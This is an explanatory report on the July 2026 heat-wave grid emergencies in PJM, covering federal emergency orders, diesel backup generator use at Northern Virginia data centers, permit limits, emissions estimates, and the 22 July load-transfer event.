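By 3 July, the Energy Department had authorized PJM to direct data centers to switch to backup generators, and PJM had warned them that it might, but neither had told them to switch. Some headlines gave the opposite impression, including TechRadar's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026), published that day. The mistake is understandable, because paragraph B of the order can give the same impression when read on its own.

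Apart from PJM's own statements, the best evidence for its account is the July log, which lists two backup generator warnings but no action and no level 3 alert. The log also records much smaller events, including two solar storm warnings, so PJM is unlikely to have left out an instruction to data centers. Such an instruction would also have been hard to keep quiet, because it would have passed through several utilities to many companies. Hanson agrees that PJM did not go beyond the warning, but relies largely on PJM's own presentations and so adds little independent support.

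The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, writing as late as 1 October that the extent to which backup generators had "actually been used in response to emergency conditions is unclear". That statement covered the whole year and every operator with such an order, including the Florida utilities, where backup generators did run in February. It therefore does not contradict PJM's account of July.

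It is also hard to confirm from public records that an order went unused, because an unused order produces no report. The Department of Energy's web page for the July backup generation order lists PJM's two requests and the department's two orders, but no notification of use. That is weak evidence that the order went unused, because the department's page for the power plant order lists no daily reports either, even though PJM filed them.

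A count of zero directed generators also does not mean that none ran. A data center might have started its engines as a precaution after a warning, and PJM's log would not show it. Other customers' generators could run without a backup generation order once PJM declared a level 2 alert. PJM's "emergency" demand response consists of customers' own generators whose permits let them run only after that alert, according to Baker. PJM called on them on both 2 and 3 July.

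### Power plants that exceeded their limits

PJM requested the emissions-limit order on 29 June because some power plants were about to reach limits in their permits and would have had to shut down or reduce output. In its application to the department, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026), PJM said some plants had "little remaining run time". It attached a list of eligible plants, Exhibit A, and promised to include only those whose owners did not object.

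The list grew quickly. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), its web page for this order, shows five updates between 30 June and 4 July. PJM submitted one of them at 5:15 p.m. on 2 July, three minutes before it declared the maximum generation emergency. The version of 1 July, PJM's *Exhibit A* (2026), already had more than 80 entries, nearly all of them for gas-fired units, about half of which can also burn oil. Four entries show the range:

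| Plant | Fuel | Approximate size | Limit lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazleton turbines, Pennsylvania | Gas or oil | 145 MW | NOx emitted per hour |
| Marsh Run unit 1, Remington, Virginia | Gas or oil | 161 MW | Short-term NOx, visible smoke, and total fuel burned over 12 months |
| Keystone diesels, Shelocta, Pennsylvania | Diesel | 11 MW | Running hours over 12 months |
| Sandy Ridge wind farm, Tyrone, Pennsylvania | Wind | 88 MW | Minimum wind speed for operation, to protect birds and bats |

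Hazleton's permit caps the turbines' hourly NOx emissions. A turbine near such a cap normally has to reduce its output or stop, but under the order it could keep running at the level PJM needed. Marsh Run, about 40 miles from the data centers around Ashburn, had a similar short-term limit. It also had a 12-month cap on fuel, which mattered more if the plant had already run a lot that year.

Of the generators on the list, the Keystone diesels most resemble a data center's backup generators, because their permit limits how many hours they may run. However, they belong to a power station, and PJM could call on them without approaching level 3. The order also let the wind farm's turbines turn in light winds, when bats are most active and the farm's permit normally requires them to stay still. This exemption had nothing to do with air pollution, and it probably added little power, because turbines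 produce little in light winds.

An entry on the list meant only that a plant was allowed to exceed its limits. Most of the listed plants did not. PJM's totals for the two July heat waves appear in Dajewski's review of the first and in Dajewski (2026), in *July Hot Weather Operations*, which covers the second:

| | 29 June–5 July | 14–17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Plants on the list | 51 | 58 |
| Units on the list | 594 | 609 |
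| Capacity on the list | 20.4 GW | 25.3 GW |
| Plants that exceeded limits | 17 | 20 |
| Units that exceeded limits | 94 | 23 |
| Capacity of those units | 3.25 GW | 5.47 GW |
| Total hours above limits | 1,107 | 692 |

The 3.25 gigawatts often quoted in news reports of the first heat wave is the combined capacity of every unit that exceeded a permit limit at some point. The units did not necessarily all run at once or at full output. The review of 9 July shows that the figure was counted afterwards, because it appears under generators that "operated above permit limit" and the hours come from the plants' owners. PJM's public statement of 10 July called it an estimate of "usage", which could be mistaken for a forecast.

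The hours must be a total across units, because a week has only 168 hours, and they average about 12 per unit. If the hours were spread evenly and each unit ran at full output, the 94 units would have produced about 38 gigawatt-hours beyond their permit limits. PJM's customers used that much in about 15 minutes at the peak on 2 July. The same calculation for 14–17 July gives about 165 gigawatt-hours, because the units were far larger on average. The second heat wave may therefore have involved more generation beyond permit limits, despite fewer total hours and lower demand. These rough figures could be several times too low if most of the hours came from the largest units.

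PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) to the department lists only two units for 6 July, the order's last day. Cordova 3, a gas unit in Illinois, ran for 24 hours, and Wagner 4, an oil-burning unit near Baltimore, ran for one. Neither was on the 1 July version of the list, so PJM probably added them later. The report does not list which limits the units exceeded, how much power they produced or what they emitted.

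Cordova's 24 hours seem surprising, since thunderstorms had already cooled much of the region. The unit may have stayed on overnight to be ready for the next day, because plants of its type take hours to restart. It may also have passed a 12-month limit, in which case it would have needed the order for every further hour, whatever the weather. Without knowing which limit applied, an outsider cannot tell whether the extra hours added much pollution or mostly reflected how hours were counted.

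Most of the extra power plant pollution in the heat wave probably came from plants that stayed within their permits. Coal plants in PJM supplied 24.2 gigawatts, up from 14.3 a week earlier, and gas plants supplied 55.0, up from 43.6, according to *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a chart from the energy policy research group EPRINC. Their combined output rose by about 21 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of all the units that exceeded a limit. Coal plants usually emit more NOx and far more sulfur dioxide per kilowatt-hour than gas plants, so the rise in coal generation alone may have affected the region's air more than the waiver did.

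## 3 July: Digital Realty runs diesel generators for demand response in Ashburn

On 3 July, dark smoke rose above ACC9, a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn, when the temperature there reached 102°F. The company said it had turned on its diesel generators as part of a PJM program that reduces demand on the grid at peak times, according to Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026), which drew on a video and photographs from that day. Other large electricity users ran diesel generators too.

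The generators ran for demand response and did not need the Energy Department's backup generation order to do so. The order was in force that day, and PJM issued its second backup generator warning, which covered Ashburn, at 5:22 p.m. By then, many demand response customers had been cutting their use for hours under contracts they had signed before the heat wave.

### How PJM calls on its customers

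Joining is voluntary, and companies called curtailment service providers pay the customers, as PJM's *Demand Response* explains. The providers also sign customers up and pass on PJM's instructions. In the largest program, load management, a customer commits to cut its power use by a set amount whenever PJM calls. It earns money both for being available and for the power it gives up. PJM's capacity auction for the year that began in June 2026 set a price of about $329 per megawatt per day. At that price, a 30-megawatt commitment is worth up to $3.6 million a year, before the provider takes its share and PJM applies its discount for demand response.

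PJM also runs an "economic" program, in which customers offer to cut their use at a price and are free to stay out. The events of 2 and 3 July were load management events. PJM called on both of the program's groups: "emergency" customers, whose generators may run only after a level 2 grid alert, and "pre-emergency" customers, a group that includes everyone else. The times for 3 July come from PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026):

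| PJM called at | Group and notice period | Cuts due from | Released at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | Pre-emergency, 60 or 120 minutes | Noon or 1:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| 1:00 p.m. | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes | 1:30 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| 2:00 p.m. | Emergency, 30, 60 or 120 minutes | 2:30, 3:00 or 4:00 p.m. | 8:45 p.m. |

With half an hour's notice, a data center can start its engines, let them reach a steady speed and then switch the building to generator power in stages. PJM pays for the drop in demand whether the customer burned diesel or switched machines off, so the meter data that customers had to submit by September cannot show how much of the response came from engines.

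ACC9 was probably in the emergency group, because its air permit allows it to run its engines this way only in a grid emergency. If so, the engines would have run for about five to six hours on 3 July, rather than the up to nine hours possible in the other group. They may well have run on 2 July too. At 5:36 p.m. that day, according to Baker, PJM told all load management customers in the Dominion, BGE and Pepco zones to cut their electricity use immediately, without waiting for their notice periods to end.

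### How much diesel may have run

The providers expected customers to cut demand by about 5,037 megawatts on 3 July, compared with 6,113 the day before. Generators account for only part of such cuts, since many customers instead shut down equipment or turn off air conditioning.

In 2024, diesel accounted for 73% of the registered capacity of customers' generators in PJM's demand response programs, and natural gas for 26%, according to PJM's annual report on those generators. PJM also wrote that emergency generators made up about a quarter of registered capability, "(2,269MWs)". The wording is ambiguous, but 2,269 megawatts is almost certainly the total for all the generators. If it covered only the emergency generators, the total would be about 9,000 megawatts, more than the 8,821 megawatts that all load management customers, with or without a generator, had enrolled for 2025–26, according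 to McAnany (2026), in *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report*.

On that reading, generators accounted for roughly a quarter of enrolled demand response, and diesel generators for a little under a fifth. The diesel total is 0.73 × 2,269, or about 1,660 megawatts. If the fleet had not grown since 2024, this was the most that diesel generators could have supplied in July 2026, with every registered engine running at its full registered capability. A more likely estimate comes from assuming that generators delivered the same fraction of their enrolled capacity as other customers. The expected cuts were 69% of enrolled load management on 2 July and 57% on 3 July, which gives about 1,150 and 950 megawatts from diesel generators.

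Data centers can only have been a small part of this. Business Insider put their share of enrollment at around 5%, based on PJM's figures. That is probably a share of megawatts rather than locations, because McAnany breaks down business types by megawatts, and 5% of the roughly 21,000 enrolled locations would be more than a thousand data centers. If data centers also provided 5% of the response, all of it from diesel generators, they ran about 310 megawatts of diesel generation on 2 July and 250 on 3 July.

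| Megawatts | 2 July | 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cuts, all customers | 6,113 | 5,037 |
| All diesel, if every registered engine ran fully | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| All diesel, if engines responded like other customers | 1,150 | 950 |
| Data center diesel, at 5% of the expected cuts | 310 | 250 |

Supplying 250 megawatts would take about 110 engines the size of ACC9's (2.25 megawatts each) at full load, or perhaps twice as many at the partial loads common in data centers. The data center share may have been higher on 3 July, a day off for many employers, because offices and factories had less demand to cut while data centers had their usual amount. The diesel estimates could easily be off by a third, partly because they use enrollment data from earlier years and PJM's new program year had begun on 1 June.

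Customers of all kinds in Dominion's zone had enrolled 779 megawatts of load management, according to McAnany. Even if data center diesels had supplied all of it, that would be about 7% of the 11 gigawatts of generators that Main counted at Northern Virginia's data centers. Most of those generators therefore took no part in demand response on 3 July.

If 950 megawatts of diesel generators across PJM's territory ran for seven and a half hours on 3 July, they produced about 7.1 million kilowatt-hours. They would have emitted roughly 46 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons at the Tier 2 limit, or about 6 at the Tier 4 limit. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because only about a quarter of the registered generator capacity had emergency permits and the rest had to meet stricter standards. However, some older engines predate the federal tiers and can exceed both limits.

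That range includes the 18 metric tons that a gigawatt of Tier 2 generators would have emitted if PJM had used its backup generation order during the 2 July warning. Ordinary demand response may therefore have produced as much diesel pollution as the order would have, but spread over 13 states instead of concentrated around Washington.

### Delaware v. EPA and the 50 hours that remain

ACC9 ran its generators for demand response, which federal rules once let emergency engines do without pollution controls. In 2010, EPA allowed these engines 15 hours a year of emergency demand response, and in 2013 it raised the limit to 100 hours. Owners could then collect demand response payments for engines they had bought only for blackouts.

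Delaware's environmental agency, environmental groups and power companies challenged the 2013 rule, and in May 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down its 100-hour allowance in *Delaware v. EPA*. The challengers had argued that engines without emission controls could underbid cleaner power plants in the capacity market, which might weaken the grid the allowance was meant to protect. The court found that EPA had not answered this objection and could not leave it to the agency that regulates power markets. It also found that EPA had not properly justified the allowance on reliability grounds. The decision took effect in May 2016, after a delay that gave grid operators and engine owners time to adjust.

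The court left the 50-hour allowance for non-emergency running in place. Its exception for local grid trouble lets the owner earn money from those hours if all of the following are true:

- The local grid operator or utility dispatches the engine.
- The purpose is to relieve local lines that might otherwise overload or suffer a voltage collapse.
- The dispatch follows established reliability procedures.
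- The power stays on the site or supports the local grid.
- The owner records the dispatch and the procedure behind it.

Conditions around Washington on 2 July come close to this description, because the lines into the three zones were near their limits and PJM gave those zones a separate instruction. The call on 3 July fits less well, because PJM made it across its whole territory, which suggests a general shortage of power. The Dominion warning that evening shows the zone had its own problem, but PJM had called on demand response hours earlier.

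EPA has not restored the 100-hour rule that a court struck down. It wrote favorably about demand response in its 2025 memo on backup engines, but a memo cannot reinstate the rule. In 2026, EPA took the position that running under an Energy Department order counts as emergency use, but this does not apply to a site that runs under a demand response contract.

### What ACC9's permit allowed

ACC9's permit is in the name of Elk Ventures, LLC, rather than Digital Realty. Virginia DEQ (2016) issued it on 7 December 2016 for a building at 21745 Sir Timothy Drive in Ashburn, the address that ENERGY STAR, the federal energy efficiency program, lists for Digital Realty's ACC9. Digital Realty acquired the original developer, DuPont Fabros, in 2017, the year the building opened, according to Data Center Map's *21745 Sir Timothy (ACC9)*. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), dated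 8 September, still lists the permit, so it very likely applied in July.

It covers 20 Caterpillar diesel generators of 2.25 megawatts each and allows them to run in three situations. Two are common to most backup generators: a sudden loss of power, and maintenance, testing or training. The third is participation in an emergency declared by an independent system operator (ISO) such as PJM. DEQ's definition of an "ISO-declared emergency" includes "capacity deficiency", or a shortage of power supply.

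PJM's call on its emergency group at 2 p.m. on 3 July implies that a level 2 alert was in effect by then, and a level 2 alert for lack of supply fits DEQ's definition well. Running before the alert would be harder to defend under this permit. The main limits are:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Running time, all 20 engines together | 2,000 engine-hours in 12 months, of which at most 560 without NOx treatment |
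| Running time, each engine | 500 hours in 12 months, of which at most 100 for maintenance and readiness tests |
| NOx, each engine | 4.3 pounds (2 kg) an hour with treatment, 42.5 pounds (19 kg) without |
| PM2.5, each engine | 0.3 pounds (0.14 kg) an hour |
| Smoke in normal running | 5% opacity, or up to 10% for one six-minute period an hour |
| Smoke at startup and shutdown | 10% opacity, or up to 20% for one six-minute period an hour |

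The hours were not a serious constraint. If all 20 engines ran for six hours, they used 120 of the 2,000 engine-hours.

Each engine has selective catalytic reduction, which injects urea into the exhaust to reduce NOx. At the permit limits, 20 engines running for six and a quarter hours could emit about 240 kilograms of NOx with the catalysts working and 2,400 kilograms without them. DEQ requires urea injection only once the exhaust is hot enough and the engine is at 20% load or more. Fifteen minutes of untreated running can emit as much NOx as two and a half hours of treated running, so several short runs, each with an untreated warm-up, may emit more than one long run.

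The catalysts do little to reduce the soot that makes diesel smoke dark. To limit soot, DEQ relied on good operation and maintenance of the engines and did not require filters.

Opacity is the share of light that a plume blocks, and even at 20% a plume looks fairly faint. The smoke in the photographs may therefore have exceeded the limit, but the photographs alone can't show whether it did. The EPA method that DEQ specifies requires an observer to judge the plume every 15 seconds and average 24 readings over six minutes. A minute of completely black smoke followed by five minutes of clear exhaust averages about 17%, which is within the limit for a startup. Large diesels often smoke briefly when they start or take on load, because fuel reaches the cylinders faster than the turbochargers can supply air. The same smoke an hour into the run would be more concerning.

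Digital Realty should have data showing how well the NOx treatment worked. DEQ requires the operator to record each engine's output, urea injection and exhaust temperature at the catalyst at least every 15 minutes while the engine runs, and DEQ can ask for the records.

In 2013, before the court's decision, Virginia DEQ issued a permit for neighboring Digital Realty buildings that let every engine at ACC2, including six without catalysts, run for up to 60 hours a year in grid emergencies. Only engines with catalysts could also run for voluntary demand response at other times. If an engine without a catalyst ran for more than 20 hours between June and August, the owner had to install one within 180 days. ACC9's newer permit has no separate category for voluntary demand response, so the building could not run its engines simply because power prices were high.

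### Why ACC9 needed no order

PJM expects customers to have the necessary permits before they enroll a generator. In *DOE 202c Emergency Order Specified Resources*, PJM's guidance to providers after the July events, Baker and Helm (2026) write that any generator in load management "should be able to operate when dispatched absent a DOE 202c order". At ACC9, the state permit already covered a grid emergency, and the instruction to run came under the demand response contract.

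Whether the 3 July run complied with federal rules is less certain. DEQ calls ACC9's engines "emergency" sets, but its permit does not exempt the owner from federal rules. If the engines are also emergency engines under federal law, the run had to fit the narrow 50-hour exception for local grid trouble; if not, they had to meet the stricter federal standard. The permit's NOx limit with treatment is close to the Tier 4 level, but the federal rule generally requires a manufacturer's certificate for the engine, and adding a catalyst on site does not provide one. PJM's "emergency" group may include many engines whose state permits restrict them to emergencies but whose federal class must be determined separately.

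None of this shows that Digital Realty broke the law. But if running the generators did violate a federal limit, the backup generation order would not have excused the violation, because PJM never directed ACC9 to run under that order.

PJM's guidance also covers customers' generators that can run only if a Section 202(c) order lifts their permit limits. A provider can ask PJM to add such a generator to the list of power sources under an emissions-limit order, and should preferably label it "202c" in PJM's records. The customer can then receive demand response payments for the grid power it gives up. Baker and Helm asked the providers how much such generation might respond in an emergency. If many data centers do this, they could earn money under an emergency order from backup engines that are currently kept out of demand response, even if PJM has not approached level 3.

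### The argument over the smoke

Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Business Insider that the practice amounted to "normalizing running our grid and protecting it with 18th-century electricity". Diesel engines date from the 1890s, not the 18th century, but she was objecting to making diesel a routine part of how the grid copes with heat.

Digital Realty can defend running the generators because doing so reduced demand when PJM needed it to. Power was so short in Dominion's zone that evening that PJM issued a warning, and each megawatt ACC9 gave up was available to other customers. With its catalysts working at the permit limit, ACC9 would emit about 0.9 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, which is three to four times the average for US power plants but a tenth of what the same engines may emit untreated. Soot is a stronger objection than NOx, because the engines released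 it close to the ground on a day when people nearby were already breathing hot, stagnant air.

In November, Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026) warned in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use* that data centers' reliance on diesel could bring residents more pollution and noise. They work for Inlyte Energy, an energy storage company that would benefit if data centers bought batteries instead. ACC9's current permit rules out everyday use because its limit of 2,000 engine-hours a year equals about four days with all 20 engines running. The warning applies more to sites that install engines permitted to run longer outside emergencies.

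Digital Realty's statement to Axios later in July about backup and testing concerned another of its buildings, so it can be true even though ACC9 takes part in demand response. People who live near one data center can't reliably tell when its generators will run from what the company says about another site.

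## 16–17 July: Vantage runs on diesel for a day in Sterling

Vantage Data Centers ran diesel generators at its VA2 site in Sterling for almost 24 hours on 16 and 17 July, after the site lost its normal power supply. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already made the region's air unhealthy. Greg Pirio, a neighbor, left home because of the noise and fumes. The director of Virginia's DEQ told him the agency had no authority to stop the generators. This account comes from Williams (2026), *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*, which draws mainly on an investigation by the television station WUSA9.

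An Energy Department order allowed PJM to call on backup generators that week, but the order was not why Vantage ran its engines. VA2 takes no power from the grid, so moving the site to diesel would not have helped PJM.

### A data center with its own power plant

VA2 is the first data center in Virginia to operate entirely off the grid, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*, an online profile of the site. Eight 16.5-megawatt turbines power it, burning gas from a pipeline that passes the property. New data centers in the area can wait up to seven years for Dominion, the local utility, to connect them. Vantage plans to shut the turbines down once Dominion can connect the site.

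VA2 needs its diesels when Vantage's own equipment fails, whereas other data centers usually start theirs because the grid has failed. In July, the company described the cause only as a power failure. A fault in one or two turbines probably would not have been enough, because the site usually had turbines to spare. The eight turbines logged a combined 47,768 hours in 2025, according to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026), which means that five or six were running on average. A day on diesel suggests a problem with something the turbines share, such as the gas supply, the controls or the switchgear. Alternatively, some turbines may have kept running while the diesels supplied the rest of the power.

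### The engines and their emissions

Virginia DEQ's September 2023 permit for VA2 covers 51 Caterpillar diesel generators of 2,750 kilowatts each. Forty-nine are emergency generators: the forty from Vantage's 2023 application and nine that DEQ had approved in April 2023. The other two are "black start" engines, which supply the electricity that the turbines need to start when the site has no other source. They are not allowed to power the servers, but they may well have run briefly at the end of the outage.

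All 51 are Tier 2 engines without exhaust treatment. Each may emit up to 53.48 pounds (24 kilograms) of NOx an hour, about 12 times the limit for one of Digital Realty's slightly smaller engines at ACC9 with its catalyst working. The VA2 limit is well above the Tier 2 certification figure for an engine of this size, probably because it applies at full load rather than to an average of several loads.

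Williams does not report how many of the engines ran, so an estimate of the day's emissions has to start from the site's power demand. The turbine records give a rough range for that demand. The turbines' pollution controls work only at half load or more, and they were working for nearly all of the turbines' operating hours in 2025. Average output that year must therefore have been between about 45 megawatts (every running turbine at half load) and 90 megawatts (every one at full load). The table also includes a middle case of 65 megawatts. The table assumes that the diesels carried the whole site for 24 hours and emitted NOx at the permit's full-load rate, or 8.8 grams per kilowatt-hour.

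| Average load on the diesels | Engines needed at full output | Diesel burned (gallons) | NOx (metric tons) | PM2.5 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 MW | 17 | 76,000 | 9.5 | 150–280 |
| 65 MW | 24 | 110,000 | 14 | 210–400 |
| 90 MW | 33 | 152,000 | 19 | 300–440 |

In the middle case, the generators supply 65 megawatts for 24 hours, or 1.56 million kilowatt-hours. At 8.8 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, they emit about 14 metric tons. The fuel figures assume that an engine burns about 193 gallons an hour at full load, which is the hourly NOx limit divided by the permit's factor of 0.277 pounds per gallon.

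The PM2.5 range is wide because the permit contains two rates. The lower figures use the hourly limit of 0.83 pounds per engine at full load. The higher figures use the factor of 0.008 pounds per gallon that Vantage must use to calculate its annual emissions. This factor probably allows for engines producing more soot at partial load. The 440 kilograms in the last row is an exception, since it is the most that 49 engines could emit in a day without exceeding the hourly limit.

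More engines probably ran than the table's minimum, since operators normally spread the load and keep some capacity in reserve. Actual NOx emissions may have been lower than the table shows, because permit limits include a margin. At the Tier 2 certification limit of 6.4 grams, the middle case comes to about 10 metric tons. Demand could have been higher in July 2026 than the 2025 average, because of the heat and because Vantage only finished building the site in September 2025.

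Even the low case is a lot of NOx for one site. The turbines emitted an average of 67 kilograms of NOx a day in 2025, so the diesels probably released more than 100 times as much. They released perhaps two to four times as much PM2.5 as the turbines do on an average day. According to Virginia DEQ, VA2's diesel generators emitted 16 metric tons (17.7 US tons) of NOx in all of 2025, and the July run may have nearly matched that in a day. The middle case is also not far below the 18 metric tons that a gigawatt of data centers would have emitted if PJM had switched them to Tier 2 diesel during its 2 July warning.

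### Smoke, noise and a neighbor's account

Edison reports in *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours* that a Code Red air quality alert was in force while the generators ran. Code Red means the air is unhealthy for everyone, not only for children, older people and those with lung or heart disease. For PM2.5, it corresponds to a 24-hour average of about 55 to 125 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with the federal daily standard of 35.

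An alert like this covers a whole region, so it shows little about the air beside VA2. The smoke was probably the larger source of fine particles across Northern Virginia. The generators would have affected the air most within a few hundred yards, where their exhaust had little time to disperse. They also added nitrogen dioxide, which is usually scarce in smoke that has traveled hundreds of miles.

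Pirio lives 200 yards from a data center (Murph 2026, *Data Center Boom*). He told WUSA9 that he went to his daughter's house in Vienna "because it was hurting my lungs". Vienna is also in Northern Virginia and probably had similar smoke, so the exhaust could plausibly explain why Sterling felt worse. But one person's symptoms can't separate the effects of smoke and exhaust, and he also wanted to escape the noise.

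Pirio measured 60 decibels at his property line, above Loudoun County's nighttime limit of 55. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, five more decibels means about three times as much sound energy, though the ear perceives a smaller change. He said he would pursue a noise complaint through the county magistrate.

By about April, the county had received a dozen complaints about VA2 in 2026 and found no violation, according to Cleanview. Members of a nearby homeowners' association called the turbine noise "intolerable" and said they could hear it indoors at all hours. Residents and county officials have pointed out that the ordinance measures overall loudness, not the low hum that turbines make. Pirio's complaint would have been stronger than those earlier ones if an official measurement had confirmed his 60 decibels.

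### Why DEQ did not stop the generators

Pirio emailed a complaint to DEQ. DEQ director Michael Rolband replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions undertaken in response to the emergency" that had taken the site's primary power source offline. Pirio told WUSA9 that this showed the system was "working just for their profits, not for us".

Most of Rolband's answer follows from the permit. The permit lets Vantage run the emergency generators after a "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" event that cuts off the site's "primary energy or power source" for reasons beyond the owner's control. Its examples include a grid failure and an on-site disaster. The turbines are VA2's primary source, so losing them can count as an emergency, as a blackout does elsewhere. Federal rules do not limit how many hours an emergency engine may run during an emergency.

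The permit restricts testing and commissioning at times when pollution is likely to be worst. From May through September, Vantage may not carry out scheduled tests between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. without special permission from DEQ. It also may not run a new engine for commissioning during those hours if the forecast air quality index for ozone is above 100. Neither limit applies in an emergency, so on 16 July the company could run dozens of generators all day.

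Annual limits do cover emergencies. Each emergency engine may run for up to 500 hours in any 12 months for all purposes, and all 51 engines together may burn up to 685,325 gallons of diesel in any 365 days. At 65 megawatts, the site would reach the fuel limit after about six days and the hours limit after almost 21 days. The July run probably used between a tenth and a quarter of the annual fuel limit, so it is unlikely to have broken either limit by itself.

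DEQ may have had more power than Rolband suggested, because whether a run counts as an emergency depends on the cause of the failure. If Vantage could reasonably have foreseen the fault, or caused it by neglecting maintenance, the run might not have qualified. Vantage has to record the cause of each emergency, each engine's hours and the fuel it burned, and DEQ may inspect those records. An inspection could lead to a penalty afterwards, but it would have done little to help Pirio that night.

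The other, a general condition near the end of the permit, requires Vantage to reduce operations or shut down at DEQ's request "as necessary to avoid violating any primary ambient air quality standard", meaning a federal limit that protects health. It has no exception for emergencies, but using it in July would have been difficult. DEQ would have needed evidence that VA2 itself was likely to cause a violation, at a time when smoke alone could push PM2.5 above the daily standard. Regulators judge compliance with that standard over three years and can exclude days affected by wildfires. DEQ would also have been asking Vantage to cut power to working servers. Rolband therefore had a possible but weak basis for asking the company to cut back.

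Virginia DEQ says it now expects stricter pollution controls on new data center generators, but only if it received the permit application on or after 1 July 2026. VA2's existing engines remain under the 2023 terms.

### The county's response

Koran Saines, who represents Sterling on the Loudoun County Board of Supervisors, responded by proposing that county staff look for ways to regulate backup generators. He planned to introduce the measure on 21 July. Saines told WUSA9 that residents had put up with noise from VA2's turbines and diesel generators "for too long". It is unclear whether the board had adopted his proposal by December 2026.

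The board did act on new data centers that week, passing a motion from another supervisor, Juli Briskman, for staff to return on 15 September with a proposal to pause applications and a legal analysis, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). A moratorium later took effect. The board then delayed a vote on setting an expiration date for 23 exempt projects, as Fox 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* reports. These measures would not change how existing sites such as VA2 use their generators.

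Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centers may be built, so local governments decide, according to News From The States. The outlet lists backup generators among the concerns behind several localities' plans to slow construction. Counties have less freedom to regulate exhaust, because a local air pollution ordinance needs the state's approval. Saines's idea would probably be easier to carry out through rules on noise, testing hours or the distance between generators and homes. Loudoun was already considering a lower decibel limit and new zoning standards for data centers, though zoning changes often don't apply to existing buildings.

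### The turbines and DEQ's emails

DEQ was in a dispute over VA2's pollution before the July outage. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, had commissioned two researchers with ties to Harvard to study the site's turbines and generators. In *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, Cork and Dominici (2026) estimated that emissions at the permit's annual limits would cause 3.4 to 6.5 early deaths across the region and $53 million to $99 million in health damage each year.

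DEQ published its rebuttal in April. Its best argument was that VA2 emits less than its permit allows. In 2025, the site emitted 47% of its annual limit for NOx and 69% of its limit for PM2.5. The PM2.5 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because DEQ calculated it by multiplying the turbines' running hours by the maximum hourly rate in the permit. It therefore doesn't show how cleanly the turbines burned fuel. The turbine tests that Vantage's permit required, carried out in September 2024, measured NOx, carbon monoxide and organic vapors, but not particles.

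Virginia DEQ also concluded that the study's health estimates were at least ten times too high. That conclusion relies partly on a comparison at a single location near a different proposed plant, where the dispersion model that the researchers used for VA2 gave a PM2.5 concentration at least five times higher than DEQ's preferred method did. But the researchers calculated the deaths and costs with another model, which has its own simplified treatment of how pollution spreads, so the factor of five may not apply to those estimates. In its reply, the Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) said that DEQ had assessed whether the site complied with regulations, while the study estimated how the permitted emissions would affect people's health.

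*Emails show how Virginia regulators downplayed data center health concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026), published on 24 July, a week after the outage, described how DEQ had prepared its rebuttal. The emails, which POLITICO obtained through a public records request, date from the spring and do not concern the July run. The council had sent Rolband the study as a courtesy two days before publicizing it in March. He forwarded it to seven staff members in less than five minutes. He told them that the council "wants to criticize DEQ" and that the agency had to produce "a defensible critique".

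Some staff objected that they weren't trained to judge health effects. "We aren't qualified to do that review," one wrote. In its published rebuttal, DEQ acknowledged that it has no expertise in health impact calculations but still called harm from the study's predicted pollution increases "unlikely". Health experts told Wittenberg that some of DEQ's claims were unfounded, including the suggestion that people are safe from soot at levels below EPA's limits. Robert Burnley, who ran DEQ from 2002 to 2006, called the rebuttal "unusual" and said it amounted to "editorializing".

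DEQ wrote that it prepared the rebuttal in response to inquiries, but the emails show that the agency began work before the study was public. They also show that Vantage had made similar arguments to Rolband, and that he sent the finished rebuttal to Vantage and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, which passed it on to reporters and lawmakers.

Rolband did not respond to Wittenberg's requests for comment. Irina Calos, a DEQ spokesperson, said that staff "did not collaborate with PEC, Vantage or any other external participants" in assessing the study. The emails, as Wittenberg describes them, show that DEQ set out to criticize the study before its staff had assessed it. They do not directly contradict Calos's statement, because Vantage could have sent Rolband its arguments without helping to write the rebuttal.

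## 22 July: data centers in Northern Virginia switch to backup power at once

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July, five days after VA2's long run on diesel, a Dominion transmission line failed. Within about 90 seconds, data centers across Northern Virginia using some 3,800 megawatts had switched from the grid to backup power. PJM had never seen a larger event of this kind. The data centers' own protective equipment made the switch. PJM had not asked the sites to leave the grid, and it no longer had a backup generation order in force.

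Neither PJM nor Dominion has published how many generators started, how long each one ran or what they emitted. A rough estimate from the size and length of the event is 5 to 9 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons.

### Six voltage dips in 80 seconds

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), by a reliability manager at PJM, describes the event and includes Dominion's preliminary findings. A cable on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the metal sleeve that anchored it, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. This caused a short circuit, which lowered the voltage nearby until circuit breakers disconnected the line. The breakers worked as designed, taking two to three cycles of the grid's alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

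Most short circuits on power lines are brief, such as those from lightning, so breakers automatically reconnect a line to see whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another dip. Dominion's log gives the sequence:

- 7:56:09: The line disconnected, reconnected at once and disconnected again.
- 7:56:25 and 7:56:30: The breakers at each end tried again in turn, without success.
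- 7:56:33: Data centers using 2,970 megawatts had left the grid.
- 7:57:25 and 7:57:30: The last two attempts failed, and the breakers stayed open.
- 7:57:40: Another 1,099 megawatts had left.

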